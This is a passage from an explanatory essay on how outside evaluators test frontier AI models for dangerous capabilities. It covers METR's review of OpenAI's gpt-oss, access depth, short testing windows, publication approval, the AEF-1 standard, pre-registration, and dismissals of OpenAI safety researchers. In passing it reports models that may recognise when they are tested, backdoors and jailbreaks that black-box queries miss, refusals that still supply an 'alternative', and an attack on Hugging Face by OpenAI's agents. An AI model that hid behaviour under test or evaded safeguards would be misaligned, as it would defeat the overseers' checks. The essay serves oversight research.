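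Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it is an imperfect test of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. These are respectable reasons, but o3 trailed the experts on ProtocolQA and beat them on the other three original tests, so dropping it would have made it harder for OpenAI to use o3 as an example of a model below High. The new test weakens the suspicion that OpenAI kept ProtocolQA for this reason, because gpt-oss and o3 both fell short of the experts on that test too.

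The last was to measure how much an open model could help with questions that closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would show little about malicious tasks. This is probably correct, but it also implies that the tests mostly leave out the requests for which an open model would be most useful to an attacker.

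OpenAI gives no public reasons for declining the other eight. METR says that OpenAI explained its decisions to METR privately.

### Thresholds that only OpenAI has seen

METR's remaining concern was what counts as High. It had asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model must beat. OpenAI explained why ProtocolQA was useful, but said it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR quotes a similar statement from the Preparedness Framework.

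METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

The two answers can both be true, since OpenAI might fix some scores in advance and then weigh them alongside other evidence. There is also a good argument for using judgement, because benchmarks go out of date and a single number can be badly wrong. But if the final decision is holistic, a model could exceed a registered score without OpenAI calling it High. If the scores decide the matter, outsiders need to know them to check the result. In the hospital example, the company decided what "substantial" help meant after seeing the study. OpenAI may not have done this, but to confirm that, someone outside the company would have had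 to hold a record of the thresholds beforehand.

OpenAI's model card gives the expert scores in the table above and describes 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold. But OpenAI did not publish a rule for combining the tests, which a reader needs when a model beats experts on some tests and not on others.

OpenAI had applied the High label to ChatGPT Agent a few weeks earlier, which counts in its favour. But the label is less of an obstacle for a hosted model, which the company can still sell with extra safeguards, whereas for gpt-oss it would have threatened the release itself.

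### The sentence METR removed

OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says so at the top and, in a footnote, describes one material change. Its discussion of the request for clear criteria originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's research paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR did so, and says its conclusions and takeaways did not change.

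Companies often keep drafts confidential, and researchers write more freely when drafts stay private. But the deleted passage was about the thresholds, the one urgent matter METR considered unresolved. A reader can infer that the published text differed from the draft on a point relevant to that dispute, but can't tell whether OpenAI had clarified its criteria, loosened them or just rewritten a paragraph.

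METR's footnote gives the subject of the cut and the reason for it, so readers know roughly where the gap is and can allow for it. METR also published criticism despite the approval requirement, stating plainly that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High and had not shared the thresholds it claimed to have.

### SecureBio and Daniel Kang

OpenAI named two other outside reviewers of the method, Daniel Kang and SecureBio. Kang is a researcher who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. SecureBio commented on OpenAI's plan and also tested the retrained model.

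SecureBio used question sets, computer-based design tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help. In the model card, OpenAI summarises gpt-oss as better than DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Wallace and colleagues report only the question sets, on which gpt-oss was about level with o3. The two accounts are compatible because they cover different tasks, but readers have only OpenAI's account of how SecureBio weighed those tasks. SecureBio does not seem to have published its own report on gpt-oss.

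SecureBio has since published its own reports on other OpenAI models. In April 2026 it published GPT-5.5's score on each test, the dates of its access, and its doubts, including whether the model's safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that OpenAI suggested ways of getting the most from the model but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. A similar report on gpt-oss would have shown whether SecureBio had reservations that OpenAI's short summary left out.

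### What the review changed

The outside review probably made OpenAI's study better at catching a dangerous model. The reviewers pushed OpenAI to train gpt-oss harder on its weakest skill, and OpenAI lists TroubleshootingBench among its responses to them. Some of the advice made the model look more capable, and some, such as correcting ProtocolQA, made models look less capable. Reviewers who only wanted to please OpenAI, or only wanted to alarm people, would not have given such mixed advice.

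OpenAI also reported a result suggesting that one of its own precautions had achieved little. It had cut the amount of biology text in some of the model's training data by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests. A developer that publishes a result like this is easier to believe on other points.

Readers cannot tell how much the review strengthened the study, because OpenAI published no version of the gpt-oss results without the reviewers' changes. The review also could not establish whether the threshold was sensible. METR says OpenAI had asked only that the justification be clear and that the evidence behind it be properly elicited. Readers can learn a lot from METR's account about whether OpenAI tested gpt-oss seriously, but METR offers no opinion on whether OpenAI should have published the weights.

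### Since the release

No outside team seems to have repeated the malicious fine-tuning and published the results, so OpenAI's worst-case estimate has not been independently confirmed or refuted.

Ordinary tests of the published model are a poor substitute, because the estimate was about what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. Some early users complained that gpt-oss did worse on unfamiliar tests than its scores on well-known ones had suggested. If they were right, the model may be less capable, and so less dangerous, than it looked at launch, but they were mostly discussing the model as shipped.

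Nobody has publicly shown the estimate to be too low in the 14 months since, which is mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if many people had tried, but repeating the study takes expert staff and perhaps more than a million dollars of computing, and Wallace and colleagues described their method only in outline to avoid helping attackers. A responsible team that got a dangerous result might take it to a government without publishing it, and a criminal would keep it secret. The public record could therefore look much the same whether OpenAI was right or wrong.

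If OpenAI kept its retrained models, an outside team could check OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores for far less than it would cost to make new ones. Finding out whether someone else could make the model more capable would still take a new attempt at retraining.

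## What evaluators may see, how long they have, and what they may publish

For its review of gpt-oss, METR worked from a draft and some transcripts, could propose only what OpenAI had time to do in 14 business days, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Most outside evaluators accept some version of these limits on access, time and publication before they start, and each limit can change what a reassuring result means.

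### From the finished product to the training records

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses its weights to turn the text so far into many intermediate numbers, called activations, and then into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot user sees only the tokens. Evaluators call this black-box access, because they can ask questions and read the answers but can't see the weights, activations or probabilities.

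Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a survey Casper co-wrote, cites that work for the point that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

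Backdoors can be very hard to find by querying a model. Suppose a model misbehaves only after five particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and a tester who sent a billion queries a second would need roughly ten million years to try them all. Dangerous abilities are usually easier to find, but a tester still has to think of the right question.

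Charnock and colleagues read published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Black-box access itself varies a lot. The table lists the main kinds of access, from shallow to deep.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | What ordinary users will get | What the model can do without its safeguards |
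| A version without refusals or filters | Ability on dangerous tasks | Whether the safeguards work; ability that needs more training to bring out |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a low score reflects refusal, a slip or real inability | Anything the model computes without writing it down |
| Answer probabilities and further training | Rare answers; what a skilled attacker could make of the model | Hidden behaviour that the extra training doesn't touch |
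| Weights and activations | Some abilities and behaviour that questions never bring out | How the model came to be that way |
| Training records | Which dangerous subjects the model studied | How much it learned from them |

Trained refusals and filters can both hide a model's ability. SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about evading the safety screening that companies apply to DNA orders. The version meant for launch refused outright, but a version without trained refusals did better than any model SecureBio had tested, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

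An evaluator with only the launch version would have reported that the model gave no help with this task. That could fairly describe what users of a hosted model would get, but it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to publish the weights.

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off its biology filters, but the model still refused many requests. It refused so often in a set of nine protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the remaining answers. On the planning task, the model declined in every run, but in many runs it then supplied an "alternative" that met much of what the task required.

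Refusals also make scores hard to compare. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 answered almost everything and scored 64.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes Opus 4 look much weaker than GPT-5.5, while excluding them makes it look stronger. Neither method shows how Opus 4 would have scored on the questions it refused, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

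Taking the safeguards off also limits an evaluation, because the evaluator then can't say how well they work. SecureBio said it could draw no clear conclusion about how reliably GPT-5.5 would refuse once released. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of organisations in June. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. A developer that wants evidence on both ability and safeguards has to supply versions with and without the safeguards, early enough for both to be tested before release.

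Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read it may notice that the model understood a question but chose not to answer it, or that it recognised it was being tested. Apollo Research raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with a low rate of deception in Apollo's tests, had recognised a test. Developers often don't show customers the full reasoning, so an outside evaluator has to ask for it.

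An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind each answer can measure things that rarely happen. If an evaluator asks a dangerous question 1,000 times and never gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, but only if they thought to look for that answer.

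Permission to train the model further matters most for open-weight models, which users can modify. Charnock and colleagues call it especially valuable in such cases, and OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss depended on it. With full access to the weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes), evaluators can also change the activations and observe the effects, or look for internal patterns associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods found harmful abilities that questions alone had missed.

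None of this guarantees a correct forecast. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. Deep access makes an evaluator less likely to miss one of the model's abilities, but it helps less with predicting what millions of users will do with the model.

### Information, and who runs the model

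Evaluators also need facts they can't get from the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: what the developer trained it on, how it will deploy the model, what its internal tests found, and what safeguards it has built. For each, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. For internal tests, the minimum might be a yes-or-no statement, and the comprehensive level would include full reports and transcripts.

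OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. This is weak evidence because METR couldn't check it. It still has some value, because signing a false statement would be a lie to an evaluator that several employees would probably know about, while staying silent about a bad internal result is only an omission. Every evaluation contract could easily require a statement like this.

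Some evaluators never run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan researchers ran a model. Similarly, OpenAI generated the GPT-2 stories that respondents in Cornell's study rated. An evaluator who designs a test but leaves another party to run it has to trust that party's account of the settings, the number of attempts and the model version.

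### Why developers hold back access

Deep access creates risks for a developer. Researchers have worked out details of a model's internal design from the probabilities it returned. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A leaked version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests would be useful to criminals. Staff also have to supervise the evaluators, often in the busiest weeks before a launch.

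Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this. A company can let evaluators work with a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or bring the evaluators to its offices. It can also give them temporary accounts and log what they open, as other industries do with auditors. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likewise calls for substantial but controlled access to internals and training data, with several layers of defence against insiders and hackers.

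A developer has much less reason to withhold a model's weights from evaluators if it plans to release them openly. A company that will publish the weights in a month loses little by giving them to a few evaluators now, unless it might still cancel the release. It may have good reason to protect its training data, and it should be careful with a version without refusals until the decision is final. But it should still find it easier than other developers to offer full access.

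The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a tool for developers to use "where appropriate" and in a "fit-for-purpose" form. This is partly sensible, since a minor update doesn't need the scrutiny of a new flagship. Charnock and colleagues similarly reserve their deepest level of access for large jumps in ability and for cases where the release depends on the result. Publishing weights will often be such a case. But when developers decide how much scrutiny a model needs, they choose the depth of access before anyone outside can say whether the model is a large jump.

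### A week in April

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is six weekdays counting both end dates and including Good Friday.

In that time, SecureBio ran four sets of questions, two sets of longer tasks and a test of refusals. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in total talking to two versions of the model, which is only about seven hours each. SecureBio still had doubts about the safeguards because it hadn't tested systematically whether a determined user could get past them.

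The earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, gives a rough idea of how a short testing window weakens the evidence. If a team has an 8% chance each working day of discovering the danger in a dangerous model, it would find it 34% of the time in five days and 81% of the time in 20. If both tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models, a model that passes the five-day test has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.0% for one that passes the 20-day test.

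Nobody has measured that daily figure, and it wouldn't be constant. In the first few days, evaluators run tests they already have, which find the obvious problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software to help the model perform, or rerun tests that failed. A short evaluation is therefore better at checking for dangers that earlier models had than for new ones, and it probably also draws out less of what the model can do.

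Extra time can also correct overestimates of risk. A test may overstate a danger because of a bug or a misread transcript, as OpenAI's first version of ProtocolQA did for biology, and an evaluator with only a week may not discover the mistake. So a developer confident that its model is safe has some reason of its own to allow more time.

A fair objection to long windows is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so after 20 days the evaluator may have studied a different version from the one the company releases. One answer is to do the slow work early, on a rough version, and repeat only the main tests on the final one. With open weights, the developer can also delay the release, because no customers on the old version need a fix. A rival's launch may make waiting expensive, but that is a commercial reason for a short evaluation, and readers of the results are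 entitled to know about it.

Evaluators also need enough time to use the access they are given. Full access to a model's weights is of little use to a team with five days, because retraining a large model and then testing it can take longer than that.

### Four ways a finding can shrink before publication

Before a company lets outsiders test an unreleased model, it normally asks them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep what they learn secret. Some agreements cover only technical details of the model, but a broad one can also cover the fact that the evaluation took place, so readers can't conclude anything from the absence of a published evaluation.

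Many developers also reserve publication review, the right to read the evaluator's report before it appears. Some may only point out errors and secrets. Others require their approval before publication, as OpenAI did in its 2019 agreements over GPT-2 and again with METR's post on gpt-oss. A right of approval affects even reports that the developer never blocks, since an evaluator who expects the developer to object to a paragraph may leave it out of the draft.

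Readers can take redactions into account only if the evaluator is permitted to mention them, as METR did in its footnote.

The summary is the least noticeable of the four. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards, and they often summarize the outside findings there in their own words. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model fails four dangerous tasks and performs at expert level on a fifth. The developer could truthfully write that the model is "below expert level on most tasks," but readers would not know that the fifth result might matter more than the other four.

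SecureBio now publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to try to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It does so for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", which leaves it some discretion. A model may have no SecureBio report because publishing the results would be hazardous, a contract prevented it, SecureBio lacked time, or SecureBio never tested the model.

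### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 a group of evaluators published minimum conditions for their own work, under the name AEF-1. The group is the AI Evaluator Forum, which, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and attach to a report. Its conditions are, in outline:

1. The evaluator has "sufficient technical access" to assess the particular features under test. The minimum is open-ended questioning of the model, and access to its internals is preferable.
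2. The evaluator has enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment.
3. The developer does not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
4. The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest (section 2.4). The checklist asks, for example, whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
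5. The evaluator decides the scope and methods of the study and how to present the results.
6. The evaluator describes its methods and results openly.
7. The evaluator protects sensitive information.

SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published its own practices on these points. It asks for model versions without filters or trained refusals, lists the versions it received, and says in its public report if they weren't enough. It keeps control of its analysis and wording, and shows developers the report in advance so they can point out confidential business information. But developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings."

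Most of these conditions require evaluators to disclose their access rather than meet a minimum. An evaluator who had only five days with the finished product can still publish if the report says so, and a careful reader will then give a passing result less weight. That's a reasonable choice, because developers who disliked a strict minimum could go without an outside study. But evaluators can follow AEF-1 and still have had poor access, so readers need to check the details.

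Adan and colleagues similarly point out that using the standard assumes the evaluator already has access, and leaves open whether the evaluator could get it again for the next model. They count credits from a model's provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for models and computing reached at most partial independence.

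Joe Bak-Coleman is a harsher critic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals and objects that its checklist asks only about current employment. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no" to the AEF-1 question. His example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, when one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

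Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, so readers could find it even though the checklist answer was "no". The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts also seems broad enough to cover a job offer. But a checklist is meant to catch what people forget or would rather not mention, and a question about the past few years and pending offers would be easy to add.

He also objects that AEF-1 can't address the use of future access as leverage, and this objection is harder to answer. An evaluator's worry about its next invitation isn't an event, so a disclosure rule can't capture it. Later proposals from the same Forum go a little further. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), for example, calls for "full editorial control", but the developer would still decide which evaluators to let in.

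### What can reasonably stay secret

A detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses this risk by sorting a study's contents into three groups.

Everyone may see the first group, which covers the research question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations, including its statistical power. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, and covers complete descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and how the testers enhanced the model. Only the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government may see the last, which covers training data, private sets of test questions and specific weaknesses of the model.

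This is a serious argument for secrecy, and it would still let readers see a fair amount. Under these tiers, Meta should have reported what size of effect its Llama 3 weapons study could detect. The tiers also protect trade secrets, mostly through the rules on training data and private datasets. The Forum would hold back specific weaknesses for security reasons, then share them more widely after a fix or a set period such as 12 months. That rule suits a hosted model, but open weights can't be fixed in this way, so a weakness in them may never become safe to publish.

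The scheme puts details of how testers enhanced the model in the restricted group, which makes a pass harder to judge. Readers need some of those details to tell whether weak elicitation explains a reassuring score. The Forum notes that many experts favour publishing them. Even the less specific disclosure it mentions as an option, such as the number of hours spent, would help a great deal.

How much gets published can also depend on the result. If a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, the researchers may keep most of the study private and announce only the overall level of risk. The Forum also reports that some experts think claims that a model *cannot* do something need more openness than usual, because explaining them is less dangerous and outsiders have to be able to check them. Developers who publish weights usually rely on such claims. On this view, their reports should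 be the most detailed, and a short reassuring report on an open-weight model should make readers suspicious. A developer can't easily argue both that its model is too weak to help an attacker and that the evidence of its weakness is too dangerous to publish. It can argue that the test questions are hazardous, which is often true, but it can publish scores without revealing the questions.

SecureBio withholds material that is hazardous or counts as protected intellectual property, but says whether each redaction materially affects its conclusions. To judge the hazard, it uses a list of requests it thinks models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and government. Following this practice, the evaluator in the invented example of the hospital, the bank and the water company could have written that it had removed the results for one of the three targets and that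 those results made its overall judgement worse. An attacker would learn very little from that, and the reader would know not to rely on the other two results.

Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what matters, which is still better than trusting the developer's. A company could undermine the practice by claiming that an embarrassing result reveals a business secret about how it built the model. SecureBio's rule forbids redaction to hide embarrassing results, but a rule on an evaluator's website binds a developer only if their contract includes it, and evaluators seldom publish their contracts.

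### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this.

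Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the attack. Balesni wrote that he was told on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, and said he never had. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave his communication with METR as the reason for firing him, only verbally and without details, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

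OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not describe the breach, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

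*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. If that's right, both sides agree that contact with such an organisation was involved, but disagree about whether the researchers shared more than they were allowed to. OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond this. Outsiders can't settle the question from what either side has published.

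The dismissals could affect later evaluations whichever side is right. An evaluator with access to a company's records needs employees to explain which records matter, what a failed test meant and which experiments nobody wrote up. Employees who don't know exactly what they may say will tend to say less, especially after three colleagues have lost their jobs. The evaluator may then miss something without realising it, and its report won't show the gap. The three researchers' letter warned of this chilling effect. Clear written rules on what staff may share with evaluators, and a named person who can approve the rest, would reduce this effect without requiring OpenAI to tolerate leaks.

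### Researchers nobody invited

Researchers without a contract don't need anyone's approval to publish. But they usually have to use the finished product through an ordinary account, which the company can close. Testing a safeguard requires trying to get past it, which may break the terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, which describes a review of seven major AI companies' policies and enforcement, notes that many companies also block requests and limit their models in ways that keep researchers from finding problems.

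Adan and colleagues report that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour. A company that offers one promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test its systems in good faith and follow certain rules. Software companies have had such arrangements for years. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers in October 2024 broadly agreed that AI evaluators need similar protection. Part 2 (2024) reports that Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles auditors face.

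Companies have some reason to be wary of promising in advance to tolerate research from anyone who claims good faith. At the workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data and others that steal parts of a commercial model. The public learns something important from both kinds of research, but a company might not want to commit to allowing them. Rules on reporting flaws privately first, and on what to do with stolen data, would address part of that worry.

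A safe harbour wouldn't give uninvited researchers deeper access to a hosted model. They would still see the finished product, with its refusals and filters, usually only after launch. Their findings are most useful for correcting a hosted model, which the company can change or withdraw.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can read its activations without an invitation and spend a year on the work, and the developer can't close their accounts or edit their reports. This is better access than METR or SecureBio normally gets, but it comes only after the decision to publish and doesn't include the training records.

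## Fixing the question and the threshold in advance

Even an evaluator with full access and plenty of time can't stop a developer from waiting until the results are in to decide which ones matter and how bad a result would be unacceptable. Other fields deal with this problem through pre-registration, in which researchers record the study's question, method, analysis and decision rule before anyone knows the results. They do this in a dated document that they can't change without anyone noticing.

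A registration can fix four things, and a developer may agree to some of them without the others.

| What the developer fixes | What it can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The question and method | Swap the outcome, the baseline or the kind of attacker after early results look bad |
| The analysis | Run several calculations and report the most reassuring one |
| The threshold, and the decision that follows from it | Redefine "dangerous" after seeing the score |
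| A promise to publish by a set date | Leave an unwelcome study in a drawer |

In the hospital example, registering the threshold would have stopped the company from redefining "substantial" help after it saw the result. Registering only the analysis would have left it free to do so. The promise to publish works only if the company registers every study, because readers who see that a model passed one registered study can't tell whether it had already failed two unregistered ones.

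### What registration changed in medicine

The American trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov grew out of a 1997 law and opened in 2000. Researchers got a stronger reason to use such registries in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) began requiring registration. *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?* (2005) explained that ICMJE journals would consider a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July of that year only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The current rule, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, requires a public entry with 24 completed fields. The editors add that registering a trial afterwards, for example when submitting the manuscript, serves none of the purposes of registration.

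*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered before publication, only two (8%) did. In 12 of those 25, some other cardiovascular measure had improved significantly, so researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome at the end.

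Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Industry support evidently doesn't guarantee a favourable result when a public body runs the trial and the researchers have declared in advance which outcome they will measure.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become directly involved in most of the later trials. Their table also shows a reason for caution that they don't discuss, which is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry opened. Many of those trials were probably already under way when they were registered. Registration could still have limited what the researchers reported, but it can't have shaped how they designed those trials.

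Registration has not stopped researchers from changing which outcomes they report, either. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against their registry entries or earlier protocols. The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter.

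*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which covers a much larger set of studies, estimates that between 29% and 37% changed at least one main outcome. This includes changes that researchers openly declared, which are often legitimate. But *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which 19 of the 23 changes that reviewers could assess favoured a statistically significant result. It also describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by 6% under another.

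Registration gave Goldacre and colleagues a record to check the published trials against, and each check took one to seven hours. If an AI developer had registered its question and threshold in advance, an outsider could presumably check a single model release in an afternoon.

A drug company usually wants a significant result, but a developer about to publish a model's weights usually wants to report no significant increase in risk. A registration for an AI risk study therefore has to guard against choices that can hide a real effect, such as recruiting too few people or using a very strict statistical test.

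### OpenAI's GPT-4 study and the choice of test

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early study in which this choice determined the main finding. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly gave half of each group only the internet and the other half GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

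Each participant answered one question about each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. Gryphon's specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

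The lack of significance depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. At the usual threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model gives no help. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons if it counted every combination. Across 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 tests each result would have needed a p-value of 0.1% or lower.

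OpenAI itself published the main criticism of this choice. It conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction. It also wrote that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas a false negative may be far more harmful in a study of risk. A strict correction makes it harder for a drug company to claim that a product works, but easier for an AI developer to report that a product is safe.

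Either analysis is defensible. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its only main measure, the same data would have shown a statistically significant benefit from GPT-4. OpenAI doesn't mention registering its analysis, so readers can't tell whether it chose the correction before or after seeing the scores, though they can see from the footnote how much the result depended on it.

The threshold had the same weakness. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as the level for increased concern, but also analysed other cut-offs. It said it wasn't clear what level of help would be dangerous, and asked how developers could set such "tripwire" thresholds in advance. When the company released gpt-oss a year and a half later, METR was still asking for OpenAI's biology criteria, and learned only that OpenAI had pre-registered thresholds internally.

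### A registered trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of study that OpenAI did not have time to run before releasing gpt-oss. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked without human guidance, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

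The registered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone could quote the 5.2% and 6.6% to reassure the public, or the 1.4 to alarm it. Because the study was registered, readers know that the first comparison was planned and the second came later.

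The planned comparison was still weak evidence because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected it only 36% of the time. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Active Site's forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 experts and forecasters with strong records, whose forecasts were 12% and 27%.

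The trial was only about one and a half times as likely to find no significant difference if AI gave no help as if it doubled the odds. A reader who thought the doubling 20% likely beforehand should still think it about 14% likely. Registration showed that nobody had picked the result, but the trial was too small to support a confident conclusion.
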